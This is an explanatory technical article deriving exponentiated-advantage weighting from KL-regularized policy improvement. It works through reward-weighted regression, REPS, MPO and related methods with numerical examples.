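# Exponentiated-advantage weighting derived from KL-regularized policy improvement

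## Policies, advantages and KL divergence

Exponentiated-advantage weighting is a technique in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act from numerical rewards. It starts from a record of situations and the actions taken in them. Each action has an advantage A, an estimate of how much more reward it leads to, on average, than typical behaviour in the same situation. The training procedure weights each action by exp(A/β), where the temperature β is a positive number that controls how strongly the weights favour better actions. It then uses supervised learning to fit a policy, a rule for choosing actions, to the weighted record. An action with zero advantage has weight 1, an action with advantage β has weight about 2.72, and an action with advantage −β has weight about 0.37.

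Roboticists still use the method in nearly this form. *Learning to Fold* (2026) describes a garment-folding system that came first online and second offline in the LeHome Challenge, a robotics competition. During training, the system samples video frames in proportion to their weights instead of multiplying each frame's loss by its weight. The two procedures agree in expectation, but sampling wastes less computation. A frame of weight e^−2, about 0.14, is drawn roughly a seventh as often as a frame of weight 1, so the program seldom has to decode its images. The same network also predicts success, garment type and other properties. Those predictions have to match the original data, so the system weights their losses to undo the effect of the sampling. *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance* (2026) includes among its baselines a version of exponential weighting extended to policies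 that generate an action by gradually reshaping random noise.

*Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control* (Peters and Schaal, 2007) introduced reward-weighted regression, the oldest of the five methods covered here. *Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation* (Abdolmaleki, Springenberg and colleagues, 2018) introduced MPO, and *Advantage-Weighted Regression* (Peng, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) introduced AWR. The other two methods date from 2020. *AWAC* (Nair, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method of the same name, and *Critic Regularized Regression* (Wang, Novikov and colleagues, 2020) introduced CRR.

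Any increasing function of the advantage would give good actions more weight than bad ones. *Distance Weighted Supervised Learning for Offline Interaction Data* (2023) gives a practical reason for choosing an exponential, which is that it keeps every weight positive. A negative weight would train the policy to make a recorded action ever less probable, with no natural stopping point. Many other functions are also positive, however. Wang and colleagues allow any non-negative weight that increases with the action's estimated quality, and they compare the exponential with a binary filter that gives weight 1 to actions with positive advantage and 0 to the rest.

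Peters and Schaal also started from a list of requirements. Their method required rewards that behave like probabilities, so they looked for a transformation of the reward that is never negative, is strictly monotonic (to leave the best solution unchanged) and has a finite integral. They chose an exponential, though other functions also meet these requirements. The choice also matters because the transformation affects how fast the policy learns. In a one-dimensional example, letting the rate of the exponential adapt during training made learning about four times faster than keeping it fixed.

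The exponential weight is derived by fixing a reference policy μ and finding the policy that maximizes expected reward minus a penalty for departing from μ. If the penalty is β times the KL divergence between the two policies, the solution multiplies μ's probability for each action by exp(A/β), where A is the action's advantage, and rescales the results to sum to 1. The derivation requires a few definitions.

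### States, actions and advantages

A state s is the information on which a choice depends, and an action a is one of the available choices. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. After each action the environment supplies a reward r, a single number, and a new state. The return is the sum of the rewards from some moment on, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

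G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates the discount with γ = 0.99. A final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17, so the faster route has the higher discounted return.

A warehouse robot is at a fork between two aisles. If it goes left, it picks up a small parcel at once for a reward of 1, and the episode ends. If it goes right, its first step into the long aisle brings a reward of −3. On the next step it finds either a parcel worth 20 or an empty shelf worth 0, with equal probability. With γ = 0.9, going right returns −3 + 0.9 × 20 = 15 if the robot finds the parcel and −3 if the shelf is empty.

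The Q-value Q(s,a) is the expected return of taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. For the left aisle it is 1. For the right aisle it is 6, the average of 15 and −3, although no single trip ever returns 6. The value V(s) is the expected return from the state when the policy picks the action as well. If the robot goes left 80% of the time, V = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 6 = 2. The advantage is the difference:

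A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

Left therefore has an advantage of −1 and right an advantage of +4. Their average, weighted by the policy's probabilities, is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 4 = 0, and Murphy notes that this average is always zero. An advantage therefore depends on the policy as well as the action. If the robot had gone right every time, V would be 6, and going right would have an advantage of 0.

Outside toy examples, the Q-values are unknown, so many methods learn an estimate of them, called the critic. Nair and colleagues train theirs with the Bellman equation, which sets the Q-value of an action equal to its immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. At the fork, the Q-value of entering the right aisle is −3 + 0.9 × 10 = 6, since the state just inside the aisle is worth 10 on average. Training adjusts the critic's parameters to shrink the gap between the two sides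 of the equation on recorded transitions.

### Maximum likelihood, with and without weights

Suppose the record holds ten visits to the fork, eight to the left and two to the right. A fitted policy π_θ, usually a neural network with parameters θ, assigns some probability to each recorded action. Maximum likelihood picks the θ that makes the whole record most probable, or, what comes to the same thing, that maximizes the sum of log-probabilities

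Σᵢ log π_θ(aᵢ|sᵢ)

If p is the probability of going right, the sum is 8 log(1 − p) + 2 log p, which peaks at p = 0.2, so the fitted policy reproduces the record. This is imitation, also called behaviour cloning. It does well when an expert produced the data, but Wang and colleagues point out that it easily fails when much of the data is random or irrelevant to the task. The robot example shows why: the sum gives every trip equal weight, even though the two trips to the right were better.

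Weighted maximum likelihood puts a factor in front of each term:

Σᵢ wᵢ log π_θ(aᵢ|sᵢ)

The best p is now the rightward trips' share of the total weight. When all weights are equal, the formula reduces to plain imitation. The advantages of −1 and +4 give the following results.

| Weighting | Weight of each left trip | Weight of each right trip | Fitted probability of right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights (imitation) | 1 | 1 | 0.20 |
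| exp(A/β), β = 20 | 0.95 | 1.22 | 0.24 |
| exp(A/β), β = 2 | 0.61 | 7.39 | 0.75 |
| exp(A/β), β = 0.5 | 0.14 | 2,981 | 0.9998 |
| Yes/no filter | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |

As β grows, the exponential weights approach 1 and the method becomes imitation learning. *CAWR* (2025) treats reward-weighted regression, AWR and AWAC as one family and derives this limit for AWAC, and Wang and colleagues note it for CRR. When β is as small as 0.5, two records out of ten almost entirely determine the outcome, so it depends heavily on the accuracy of two estimates.

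The filter and the exponential weights behave differently when the actions are close in value. Suppose the left parcel is worth 5.875 instead of 1. The advantages shrink to −0.025 and +0.1, so the choice of aisle hardly matters. The yes/no filter still sends the robot right every time, because 0.1 is positive. Exponential weights with β = 2 raise the probability of going right only from 0.20 to 0.21. With exponential weights, how far the fitted policy departs from the recorded behavior depends on how much there is to gain, as one would expect if departures were penalized.

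### KL divergence

The price needs a measure of how far one policy has moved from another. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, of a distribution P from a distribution Q is

KL(P‖Q) = Σₓ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x))

It is the average log-ratio of the two probabilities, with P supplying the probabilities for the average. It is zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise. Despite the talk of distance it is not symmetric, and a case with two actions is enough to see this. Let the target policy π*, the ideal that training aims at, choose each action half the time, and let the fitted policy π_θ choose the first 99% of the time and the second 1%. With natural logarithms,

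KL(π*‖π_θ) = 0.5 log(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.01) = −0.342 + 1.956 = 1.614

KL(π_θ‖π*) = 0.99 log(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 log(0.01/0.5) = 0.676 − 0.039 = 0.637

Both lines compare the same two policies, but the first figure is two and a half times the second. The difference comes mainly from the second action, which the target takes half the time and the fitted policy almost never takes. The second line averages over the fitted policy's probabilities, so that action's term is weighted by only 0.01. If the fitted policy never took that action, the first divergence would be infinite and the second would be 0.693.

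From here on, forward KL means KL(π*‖π_θ), which penalizes the fitted policy π_θ for giving low probability to actions that the target π* takes. Reverse KL means KL(π_θ‖π*), which penalizes π_θ for taking actions that π* avoids. Maximum likelihood on actions drawn from a fixed distribution P minimizes the forward KL, KL(P‖π_θ), because θ appears only in the term −Σ P(a) log π_θ(a), which is the negative of the average log-probability being maximized.

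The penalty for leaving the reference policy is a separate use of KL, and it puts the new policy first, as KL(π‖μ). Suppose the robot, whose reference policy goes right 20% of the time, switches to going right always. The divergence is log(1/0.2) = 1.61. At β = 2 the penalty is 3.22 and the expected advantage is 4, which leaves 0.78. Keeping the reference policy would give 0, so the switch is an improvement, though some mixture of the two aisles may do better still. With this order of KL, the penalty is infinite if π ever takes an action that μ never takes, whatever that action's advantage, but it stays finite if π only drops some of μ's actions.

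It helps to check the order of the KL arguments in each paper, because several use both orders. Peng and colleagues limit KL(π‖μ) when they define the ideal policy and minimize the forward KL when they fit a network to it. Abdolmaleki and colleagues note that the KL in their improvement step is the reverse of the one in TRPO and PPO, two widely used algorithms that also restrict how far a policy moves in one update. Symbols vary too. The temperature is η in the MPO solution and λ in *CAWR*, where a subscript β marks the policy that produced the data.

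### A language model as a policy

A language model fits these definitions without any change. In the simplest version, which Murphy uses for training on single exchanges, the prompt is the state, the whole response is the action, and the episode ends when the response does. The model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so the probability of a response is a product:

π_θ(a|s) = π_θ(a₁|s) × π_θ(a₂|s, a₁) × … × π_θ(a_T|s, a₁, …, a_T₋₁)

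The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so a weight on the response multiplies every term in that sum. Murphy also gives a token-by-token version, in which the state is the prompt plus everything written so far, each action appends one token, and the reward is zero until the last token. Both versions describe the same model and the same total reward.

Pretraining, in which a model learns to continue text from a large corpus, is maximum likelihood on a fixed dataset, so it is imitation in the sense defined above. Rewards are introduced after pretraining. For a mathematics problem, the reward can be 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Nothing follows the response, so its return equals its reward, and the value of the prompt is the average reward over the model's own responses to it. If a model solves a problem 30% of the time, a correct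 response has an advantage of 0.7 and a wrong one has an advantage of −0.3. With β = 0.5, the exponential weights are 4.06 and 0.55, so a correct response has about seven times the weight of a wrong one in training.

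## The best policy under a KL penalty

Take a single state and suppose that the advantage of every action is known. The problem is to find the policy π that maximizes

J(π) = E_π[A] − β KL(π‖μ)

where E_π[A] = Σₐ π(a)A(a) is the expected advantage when π picks the action. Without the penalty the answer would be to take the best action every time. Peters, Mülling and Altün (2010), in *Relative Entropy Policy Search*, explain why that answer is a bad one when the advantages come from limited data. A policy that always takes the best action seen so far stops exploring and often settles on a poor solution. It also abandons any state in which past trials happened to include only bad actions.

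This section uses an example with three actions, whose rewards are 0, 1 and 2. The reference policy μ takes them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and β = 1. Using rewards instead of advantages does not change the solution, as the discussion of baselines below explains. The reference policy has an average reward of 0.70 and no penalty. Always taking the third action gives a reward of 2 but has a divergence of log(1/0.2) = 1.61, so J is only 0.39. The best policy lies between these two.

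### Solution by a Lagrange multiplier

The probabilities have to sum to 1. A Lagrange multiplier λ handles this constraint by putting a price on violating it:

L = Σₐ π(a)A(a) − β Σₐ π(a) log(π(a)/μ(a)) − λ(Σₐ π(a) − 1)

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each π(a) is zero:

A(a) − β log(π(a)/μ(a)) − β − λ = 0

Solving for π(a) gives μ(a) exp(A(a)/β) times exp(−1 − λ/β). The last factor is the same for every action, so it has to be whatever number makes the probabilities sum to 1. The solution is therefore the target policy:

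π*(a) = μ(a) exp(A(a)/β) / Z, with Z = Σₐ μ(a) exp(A(a)/β)

| Action | μ | Reward r | exp(r) | μ × exp(r) | π* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.179 |
| Second | 0.3 | 1 | 2.718 | 0.815 | 0.292 |
| Third | 0.2 | 2 | 7.389 | 1.478 | 0.529 |
| Sum | 1.0 | | | 2.793 | 1.000 |

Expected reward rises from 0.70 to 1.35. The divergence KL(π*‖μ) is 0.323, which leaves J = 1.027.

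The derivative condition requires A(a) − β log(π(a)/μ(a)) to be equal for all actions. If it were higher for one action than for another, moving a little probability to the action with the higher value would raise J. The target policy takes the third action 2.65 times as often as μ does, and 2 − log 2.65 = 1.027. For the first action the ratio is 0.358, and 0 − log 0.358 is also 1.027.

This argument ignores the constraint that probabilities cannot be negative, and it assumes that a zero derivative guarantees a maximum. Belousov and Peters (2018) address the first problem in *f-Divergence constrained policy improvement*. The derivative of the KL penalty contains log(π(a)/μ(a)), which falls without limit as π(a) approaches zero, so the best policy keeps some probability on every action that μ takes. Latham and Moharrami (2026) address the second using convexity in *Offline Constrained RLHF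 with Multiple Preference Oracles*. Expected reward is linear in π and the divergence is strictly convex, so J is strictly concave, and the point where its derivative is zero is its only maximum.

### Solution by an identity

There is a shorter proof that needs no derivatives. Taking the logarithm of the formula for π* and rearranging gives

A(a) = β log Z + β log(π*(a)/μ(a))

Now substitute this for A(a) in J(π), where π is any policy that takes only actions μ also takes. The two terms containing log μ(a) cancel, and what remains is

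E_π[A] − β KL(π‖μ) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*)

The term β log Z does not depend on π. Since KL(π‖π*) is zero at π = π* and positive everywhere else, π* is the unique maximizer, and the maximum is β log Z. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, derives the result from a more general identity and stresses that the proof otherwise needs only the non-negativity of KL.

The identity also gives the loss from using any other policy, which is β times its divergence from the target. The last column below lists this loss as the shortfall.

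| Policy | Expected reward | KL from μ | J | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy μ | 0.700 | 0 | 0.700 | 0.327 |
| Each action one third of the time | 1.000 | 0.070 | 0.930 | 0.097 |
| Always the third action | 2.000 | 1.609 | 0.391 | 0.637 |
| Target policy π* | 1.350 | 0.323 | 1.027 | 0 |

For the warehouse robot at β = 2, the target policy scores 1.35, compared with 0.78 for going right always.

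The proof assumes that Z is finite. Dymetman notes that this always holds when there are finitely many actions or when the reward has an upper bound. With continuous actions, Z can be infinite. For example, if μ is a standard normal distribution and the reward is a², Z is infinite for every β ≤ 2, and no best policy exists.

The same rearrangement works with additional penalties. *FERPO* (2026) also penalizes low entropy, with coefficient τ, which favours randomness in the policy. In the notation used here, the solution is proportional to μ(a)^(β/(β + τ)) · exp(Q(a)/(β + τ)). The temperature is the sum of the two penalty coefficients, β + τ, and the exponent on μ(a), which is less than 1, flattens the reference policy.

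### A hard limit instead of a price

Choosing β directly is awkward because rewards come in arbitrary units and KL does not. For example, multiplying every reward by ten while keeping β = 1 has the same effect as cutting β to 0.1. Abdolmaleki and colleagues give this dependence on reward scale as their reason for replacing the penalty in MPO with a limit, so that the problem becomes maximizing E_π[A] subject to KL(π‖μ) ≤ ε.

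The solution has the same form. A Lagrange multiplier for the limit adds β(ε − KL(π‖μ)) to the expected advantage, which is J(π) plus the constant βε. The best policy for any given β is still π*, but β has become an unknown to solve for. For every β > 0 and every policy within the limit,

E_π[A] ≤ E_π[A] + β(ε − KL(π‖μ)) ≤ βε + β log Z

The first inequality holds because the added term is nonnegative, and the second follows from the identity. The right-hand side, g(β) = βε + β log Z, is the dual function. Each value of β gives an upper bound on the objective for any permitted policy, and some permitted policy attains the lowest of these bounds.

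The minimum of g is easy to find because g is convex. For each fixed policy, the middle expression is a straight line in β, and g is the highest of these lines at each β. The slope of g is ε − KL(π*‖μ), where π* is the target policy for that β, so the minimum is where the divergence equals ε. With ε = 0.323 in the example, g is 1.468 at β = 0.5, 1.350 at β = 1 and 1.507 at β = 2. The minimum is at β = 1, and its value is the expected reward of π*. A limit of 1.609 or more would permit always taking the third action, so the constraint would have no effect and β would fall to zero.

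Limiting the average divergence across states gives every state the same β. The policy then moves far from μ in states where the actions differ greatly in value and stays close to it elsewhere. Peng and colleagues derive AWR from a limit of this kind, but in their experiments they set β to a constant instead of solving for it.

Other constraints enter the exponent in the same way. Latham and Moharrami consider a language model that serves one group of users and must guarantee a minimum expected reward to a second, protected group. Their solution is proportional to μ(a) exp((r₁(a) + c r₂(a))/β), where r₁ and r₂ are the two groups' rewards and c is the multiplier for the guarantee. Minimizing a convex dual function gives c as well.

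### Properties of the target policy

Subtracting the same number b from every action's advantage multiplies both Z and each term μ(a) exp(A(a)/β) by exp(−b/β), so π* does not change. Rewards, Q-values and advantages therefore give the same target policy, provided that the number subtracted depends only on the state. In the example, using the advantages −0.7, 0.3 and 1.3 lowers Z from 2.793 to 1.387 but leaves the three probabilities unchanged. The choice of baseline matters only when a network has to learn from finite data. However, Latham and Moharrami point out that human comparisons between responses to the same prompt reveal only differences in reward, so they cannot be used to check whether a policy meets an absolute minimum such as the protected group's guarantee.

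The formula multiplies μ(a), so an action that the reference policy never takes keeps probability zero, however good it is. If the example had a fourth action with reward 10 that μ never took, the target policy would stay the same. If μ took that action once in a thousand times, the target policy would take it 89% of the time. When some reference probabilities are zero, Latham and Moharrami restrict the problem to the remaining actions and offer no guarantee about the excluded ones.

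Conversely, an action with positive reference probability never drops to zero probability. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes from this that a KL-penalized text generator cannot collapse onto a few outputs. That is true only in the strict sense that every probability stays above zero. When β is small, nearly all the probability can still concentrate on a few outputs, as the table shows.

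| β | π* | Expected reward | KL(π*‖μ) | β log Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.465, 0.308, 0.227 | 0.762 | 0.003 | 0.731 |
| 2 | 0.325, 0.322, 0.353 | 1.028 | 0.084 | 0.861 |
| 1 | 0.179, 0.292, 0.529 | 1.350 | 0.323 | 1.027 |
| 0.5 | 0.037, 0.163, 0.801 | 1.764 | 0.915 | 1.306 |
| 0.1 | 0.000, 0.000, 1.000 | 2.000 | 1.609 | 1.839 |

At β = 0.1, the first two actions have a combined probability of about 0.00007. As β approaches zero, π* concentrates on the highest-reward action that μ takes. If several actions tie for the highest reward, they split the probability in proportion to μ. As β grows, π* approaches μ, and the maximum of J, β log Z, falls from the highest reward among the actions μ takes toward the average reward under μ.

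The last property is a guaranteed gain. The target policy scores at least as well on J as the reference policy does, and the reference policy pays no penalty. Hence

E_π*[A] − E_μ[A] ≥ β KL(π*‖μ)

If π* differs from μ, it raises expected advantage by at least the KL penalty. Setting π = μ in the identity shows that the gain is exactly β times the sum of KL(π*‖μ) and KL(μ‖π*). In the example that is 0.323 + 0.327 = 0.650, the full rise from 0.70 to 1.35. The guarantee applies to the advantages used in the formula, so if a critic's estimates of them are wrong, the true gain can be smaller or even negative. It also covers only a single decision, and extending it to a sequence of decisions takes a further argument.

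### Why KL gives an exponential

Other penalties lead to other weights. Belousov and Peters solve the same one-state problem for a broad class of penalties called f-divergences, D(π‖μ) = Σₐ μ(a) f(π(a)/μ(a)), where f is convex and f(1) = 0. Setting the derivative to zero now gives

A(a) − β f′(π(a)/μ(a)) = λ

so π(a) is μ(a) times h((A(a) − λ)/β), where h is the inverse function of f′. For KL(π‖μ), f′ can be taken as the logarithm, and its inverse is the exponential.

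Since exp((A − λ)/β) = exp(A/β) × exp(−λ/β), the multiplier separates out as a common factor, and dividing by Z removes it. With most other choices of h, λ stays inside the function and depends on every action's value at once. In *Entropic Regularization of Markov Decision Processes* (2019), Belousov and Peters find a closed form for only two cases in the one-parameter family they study most closely, the exponential and the linear, and they attribute this to the simple way both functions act on sums. The exponential is very convenient for weighted training because a program can compute exp(A/β) for one recorded action without knowing the values of the alternatives.

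The linear case comes from the Pearson χ² divergence, with f(x) = ½(x − 1)². Its solution is μ(a)(1 + A(a)/β) as long as β exceeds the size of the most negative advantage, which is 0.7 in the example. Below that value, the formula would make the worst action's probability negative, so the best policy gives that action zero probability. The table compares these weights with the exponential weights and with those from reversing the arguments of KL.

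| Penalty | Weight on μ(a) | Policy at β = 1 | Policy at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL(π‖μ) | exp((r − λ)/β) | 0.179, 0.292, 0.529 | 0.037, 0.163, 0.801 |
| Pearson χ² | 1 + (r − λ)/β, or 0 if negative | 0.150, 0.390, 0.460 | 0, 0.360, 0.640 |
| KL(μ‖π) | β/(λ − r) | 0.212, 0.222, 0.566 | 0.117, 0.132, 0.750 |

*EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives the optimal policy for the reversed penalty, KL(μ‖π). In that policy, λ must be larger than the highest reward. Poor actions lose probability much more slowly under this penalty. At β = 0.1, the first two actions together keep about 5% of the probability, compared with 0.007% under KL(π‖μ).

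However, reversing the KL does not prevent collapse. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026), which analyses language models that settle on a single way of solving problems, shows that all strategies except the best have a total probability of at most β(1 − μ_best)/Δ. Here μ_best is the reference probability of the best strategy, and Δ is its lead in reward over the runner-up. The total therefore falls below any chosen level when Δ is large enough relative to β.

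The exponential therefore follows from penalizing the KL divergence with the new policy as its first argument, not just from preferring to stay near μ. Much of the case for this penalty is that it has a convenient solution.

### From the Gibbs distribution to policy search

The formula was used in statistical physics long before reinforcement learning. There, the Gibbs distribution (also called the Boltzmann distribution) gives a state of energy E a probability proportional to exp(−E/T), where T is the temperature in suitable units. This distribution minimizes average energy minus T times entropy. Reward corresponds to negative energy and β to temperature, which is why β is called the temperature. If μ takes k actions with equal probability, KL(π‖μ) equals log k minus the entropy of π, so the policy problem and the physical one are the same.

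According to Dymetman, several fields arrived at this result separately. Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007 found it in control problems where the penalty on control is KL or a related quantity, and Ziebart derived the entropy version for reinforcement learning in 2010. Dymetman says researchers who fine-tune language models later rediscovered much of this independently. Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, apply the formula with an unusual reward, the log-probability the model gives to its own response, which uses no outside information about which response is correct. The target is then μ raised to the power 1 + 1/β, a sharper version of the original model. With β = 1, the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11.

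The derivation that AWR follows comes from relative entropy policy search, or REPS, the method that Peters and colleagues introduced in 2010. Relative entropy is another name for KL divergence. REPS limits the divergence between whole distributions over states and actions, so it also needs constraints that keep the state frequencies consistent with how the environment moves from state to state. The multipliers for those constraints turn out to act as a value function. The exponent contains the immediate reward plus the expected value of the next state minus the value of the current one, which has the form of an advantage. A standard numerical optimizer minimizes the dual function over the temperature and the value function together. (The published derivation has a sign error in one constant, but normalization absorbs it and the result is correct.)

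REPS learned faster than two policy-gradient methods on three small test problems, each averaged over 150 runs. It also outperformed SARSA, a value-learning algorithm, at driving an underpowered simulated car up a hill. Peters and colleagues partly credit the multiplication by the previous policy, which removes bad actions faster. This multiplication also makes the starting policy important. In a simulated table-tennis task, where REPS learned to choose among ready-made strokes, learning could stall at about 39% success when the starting policy succeeded about 24% of the time, while better starting policies led to as much as 59%. The experiment does not isolate the cause, but an action that has become rare under one policy needs a larger weight to become likely under the next.

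Peters and colleagues also noticed that reward-weighted regression led to almost the same update when each trial counted as a single decision. One of them had introduced that method three years earlier from a different starting point. They wrote that the relation between the two methods was not yet fully understood.

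## The current policy as reference: reward-weighted regression and MPO

Reward-weighted regression was derived from statistical inference. It treats success as a random event that is more likely when the reward is high, and infers which actions probably led to it. The resulting distribution over actions is again the target policy. MPO builds on the same argument and adds a learned critic. In both methods the reference policy μ is the current policy, so the reference changes with every update.

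### Policy search as inference

Suppose that after action a, success O occurs with probability c · exp(r(a)/β), where the constant c is small enough to keep every probability at or below 1. In the three-action example, with β = 1 and c = exp(−2), the actions succeed with probabilities 0.135, 0.368 and 1. A system that follows μ then succeeds 37.8% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a success came from action a is

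P(a|O) = μ(a) exp(r(a)/β) / Z

which is π*(a). For the third action it is 0.2/0.378 = 0.529, as before. The target policy is therefore the distribution of actions among the successes.

To improve a policy π, one can try to raise its probability of success. With a neural network this is awkward, because log P(O) is the logarithm of a sum over all actions. An auxiliary distribution q gets around the problem. The logarithm is concave, so the log of an average is at least the average of the logs (Jensen's inequality), and for any q

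log P(O) = log Σₐ q(a) · π(a)P(O|a)/q(a) ≥ E_q[r]/β − KL(q‖π) + log c

Multiplying the right-hand side by β gives the previous section's KL-penalized objective, with π as the reference, plus a constant. The best q is therefore the target policy π*, and for any other q the bound is below log P(O) by KL(q‖π*). In the example, log P(O) is −0.973. The bound is −1.300 for q = μ and exactly −0.973 for q = π*.

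Expectation-maximization (EM) is a standard statistical procedure that improves such a bound in two alternating steps. The E-step holds the policy fixed and sets q to the target policy, which makes the bound equal to log P(O). The M-step holds q fixed and changes the policy to raise the bound. Only the term E_q[log π_θ(a)] depends on θ in this step, so the M-step is weighted maximum likelihood. The probability of success never falls, because log P(O) is always at least as large as the bound and the M-step never lowers the bound.

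The bound contains a single divergence, KL(q‖π). The E-step adjusts q and the M-step adjusts π, which is why these methods penalize KL with the new distribution first but fit the network by forward KL. The procedure improves the average of exp(r/β), which does not always improve the average reward.

When a task takes many steps, q becomes a distribution over whole trajectories, and the inference can attribute lucky outcomes to good actions. On the warehouse robot's rightward trips, the return is 15 if the parcel is there and −3 if the shelf is empty. With β = 2, more than 99.9% of the successes on the right come from trips that found the parcel, but no policy can control where the parcel is. Abdolmaleki and colleagues prevent this error by requiring q to use the environment's real transition probabilities, so that q can change only the actions. The transition terms then cancel in the divergence,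 leaving a KL penalty on the action probabilities in each state visited.

### Reward-weighted regression

Peters and Schaal developed their method for operational space control, which means specifying the motion of a robot's hand in three-dimensional space while the motors act on the joints. An arm with more joints than the task needs can produce the same hand acceleration with infinitely many motor commands. Analytical controllers pick one using a model of the arm's masses and forces, and small errors in that model can make the system unstable. Peters and Schaal wanted to learn the controller without such a model.

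The reward for a command is minus its squared distance from a default command that compensates for gravity and pulls the arm toward a rest posture. The command must also produce the required hand acceleration. The training data meet this condition because the system records the hand's actual acceleration and treats it as the required one. The reward is then needed only to rank commands that produce the same acceleration. Each command counts as a separate decision with an immediate reward.

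The algorithm follows the EM scheme that Dayan and Hinton proposed for reinforcement learning in 1997. In the E-step, each recorded command gets a weight proportional to its transformed reward u(r). The weights don't include the policy's probabilities because the commands were sampled from that policy, so their frequencies already reflect those probabilities. The M-step maximizes the weighted likelihood. Because the policy is a normal distribution whose mean is a linear function of state features, this amounts to weighted linear regression, which has an exact solution and needs no learning rate. The new variance is the weighted average of the squared errors, and it sets the amount of exploration.

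The transformation is u(r) = τ exp(−τr) for positive r. As printed, it decreases with r, so r has to be read as a cost. In terms of reward, the weight is exp(reward/β) with β = 1/τ. The M-step also updates τ, which amounts to setting the new β to the weighted average cost. Suppose a robot tries commands 10, 12 and 20 in one state, at costs of 1, 2 and 6, and β is 3. The weights, scaled to sum to 1, are 0.52, 0.38 and 0.10. The mean command is 11.7, compared with 14 for plain imitation, and the standard deviation is 2.9 instead of 4.3. The next β is 1.87. The temperature β falls as costs fall, and multiplying all costs and the starting β by ten leaves the weights unchanged.

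Regression is risky in this task because the average of two valid commands may be invalid. Peters and Schaal therefore divided the state space into regions where the arm behaves almost linearly, so that averaging commands that produce the same acceleration gives a command that still produces it. They trained a separate linear controller in each region, with its own τ. The initial data came from random movements made by a simple controller, and later data came from running the learned policy.

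Peters and Schaal tested the method on two simulated arms. A planar arm with three joints learned to trace a figure eight after about two hours of real-time training, and its motor commands were almost identical to the analytical optimum. A seven-joint arm trained for about six hours and tracked the path nearly as well, though its commands were further from optimal. Work on the physical arm was still in progress. The tests show that the method can recover a known solution, but they did not compare it with any other learning algorithm on the arms.

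### Convergence and the exponential transformation

EM guarantees that the objective never gets worse, but in general it can stop at a local optimum or a saddle point. Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*, gave the first proof that reward-weighted regression reaches the best policy. They assume positive rewards, exact values and a policy that can represent any distribution. They also weight actions by the return itself, without an exponential. One round of the update is then

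π_new(a|s) = π(a|s) Q(s,a)/V(s)

The old Q-value, averaged over the new policy's actions, exceeds V(s) by Var(Q(s,a))/V(s), where the variance is taken under the old policy. The update therefore improves the policy wherever the available actions differ in value. Repeated updates concentrate on the best actions, provided that the first policy gives every action some probability (and, with continuous actions, varies smoothly enough). The error shrinks at least geometrically with finitely many states and actions, but can shrink more slowly with continuous ones.

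Štrupl and colleagues illustrate the result in a small grid of four rooms, where 100 runs from random starting policies converged smoothly. Their theorem does not cover neural networks, for which they expect convergence to a local optimum at best.

One can handle negative rewards by first adding a constant to every reward, but the choice of constant affects how fast the policy improves. Adding 1 to the rewards in the three-action example makes them 1, 2 and 3, and a single round raises the third action's probability from 0.20 to 0.35. Adding 10 raises it only to 0.22. An exponential weight avoids this problem because a constant added to every reward cancels in the normalization.

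However, transforming the reward can change which policy is best. Peters and Schaal required the transformation to be strictly increasing to prevent this, but that condition is too weak. An appendix to *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* gives a counterexample with two actions. The first always pays 1. The second pays 2 one third of the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of 2/3. Replacing each reward r by 3^r, which is exp(r/β) with β = 0.91, gives the first action a value of 3 and the second an average of (1 + 1 + 9)/3 = 3.67, so the worse action now ranks higher.

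Repeating the update makes the mistake worse. Each round multiplies the odds of the second action by 3.67/3 = 1.22, so a policy that starts at 50% takes it 88% of the time after ten rounds. The exponential ranks these two actions wrongly when β is below 1/log 2, or about 1.44, and correctly at higher temperatures. This threshold depends on the reward distributions, which are usually unknown.

The convergence proof permits only linear transformations of the reward, so it does not extend to exponentiated random rewards. The counterexample rules out any proof that would cover them in general. The problem matters less for the robot arms, where the reward is a fixed function of the state and the command, so any increasing transformation leaves the best command in each state unchanged. It also arises only when the exponential is taken before averaging over chance. In the counterexample, exponentiating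 the expected rewards, 1 and 2/3, would keep them in the right order at every temperature. MPO exponentiates expected values, which it estimates with a critic.

### MPO step by step

MPO still alternates between reweighting and fitting, but it doesn't have to rely on the actions the system happened to take.

1. The system acts with its current policy and adds the resulting trajectories to a replay buffer, a store of past experience.
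2. It trains a critic on the buffer to estimate the current policy's Q-values. Older policies produced much of this data. Abdolmaleki and colleagues correct for that with a method called Retrace, which reduces the influence of later rewards when the current policy would have been less likely to take the recorded actions.
3. It draws a batch of states from the buffer and samples several new actions for each state from the current policy. The critic gives a Q-value for every one of them, so the system does not have to try them out.
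4. In the E-step, it gives action i in state j the weight exp(Q_ij/β), divided by the sum of these terms over the actions sampled in that state. Gradient steps on the dual function keep adjusting β so that the average KL divergence stays near a limit ε, which is 0.1 in the main experiments.
5. In the M-step, it trains the policy network by weighted maximum likelihood on the sampled actions, under a second KL limit.
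6. After a fixed number of training steps (1,000 in the published pseudocode), the fitted policy becomes the new reference and the cycle starts again.

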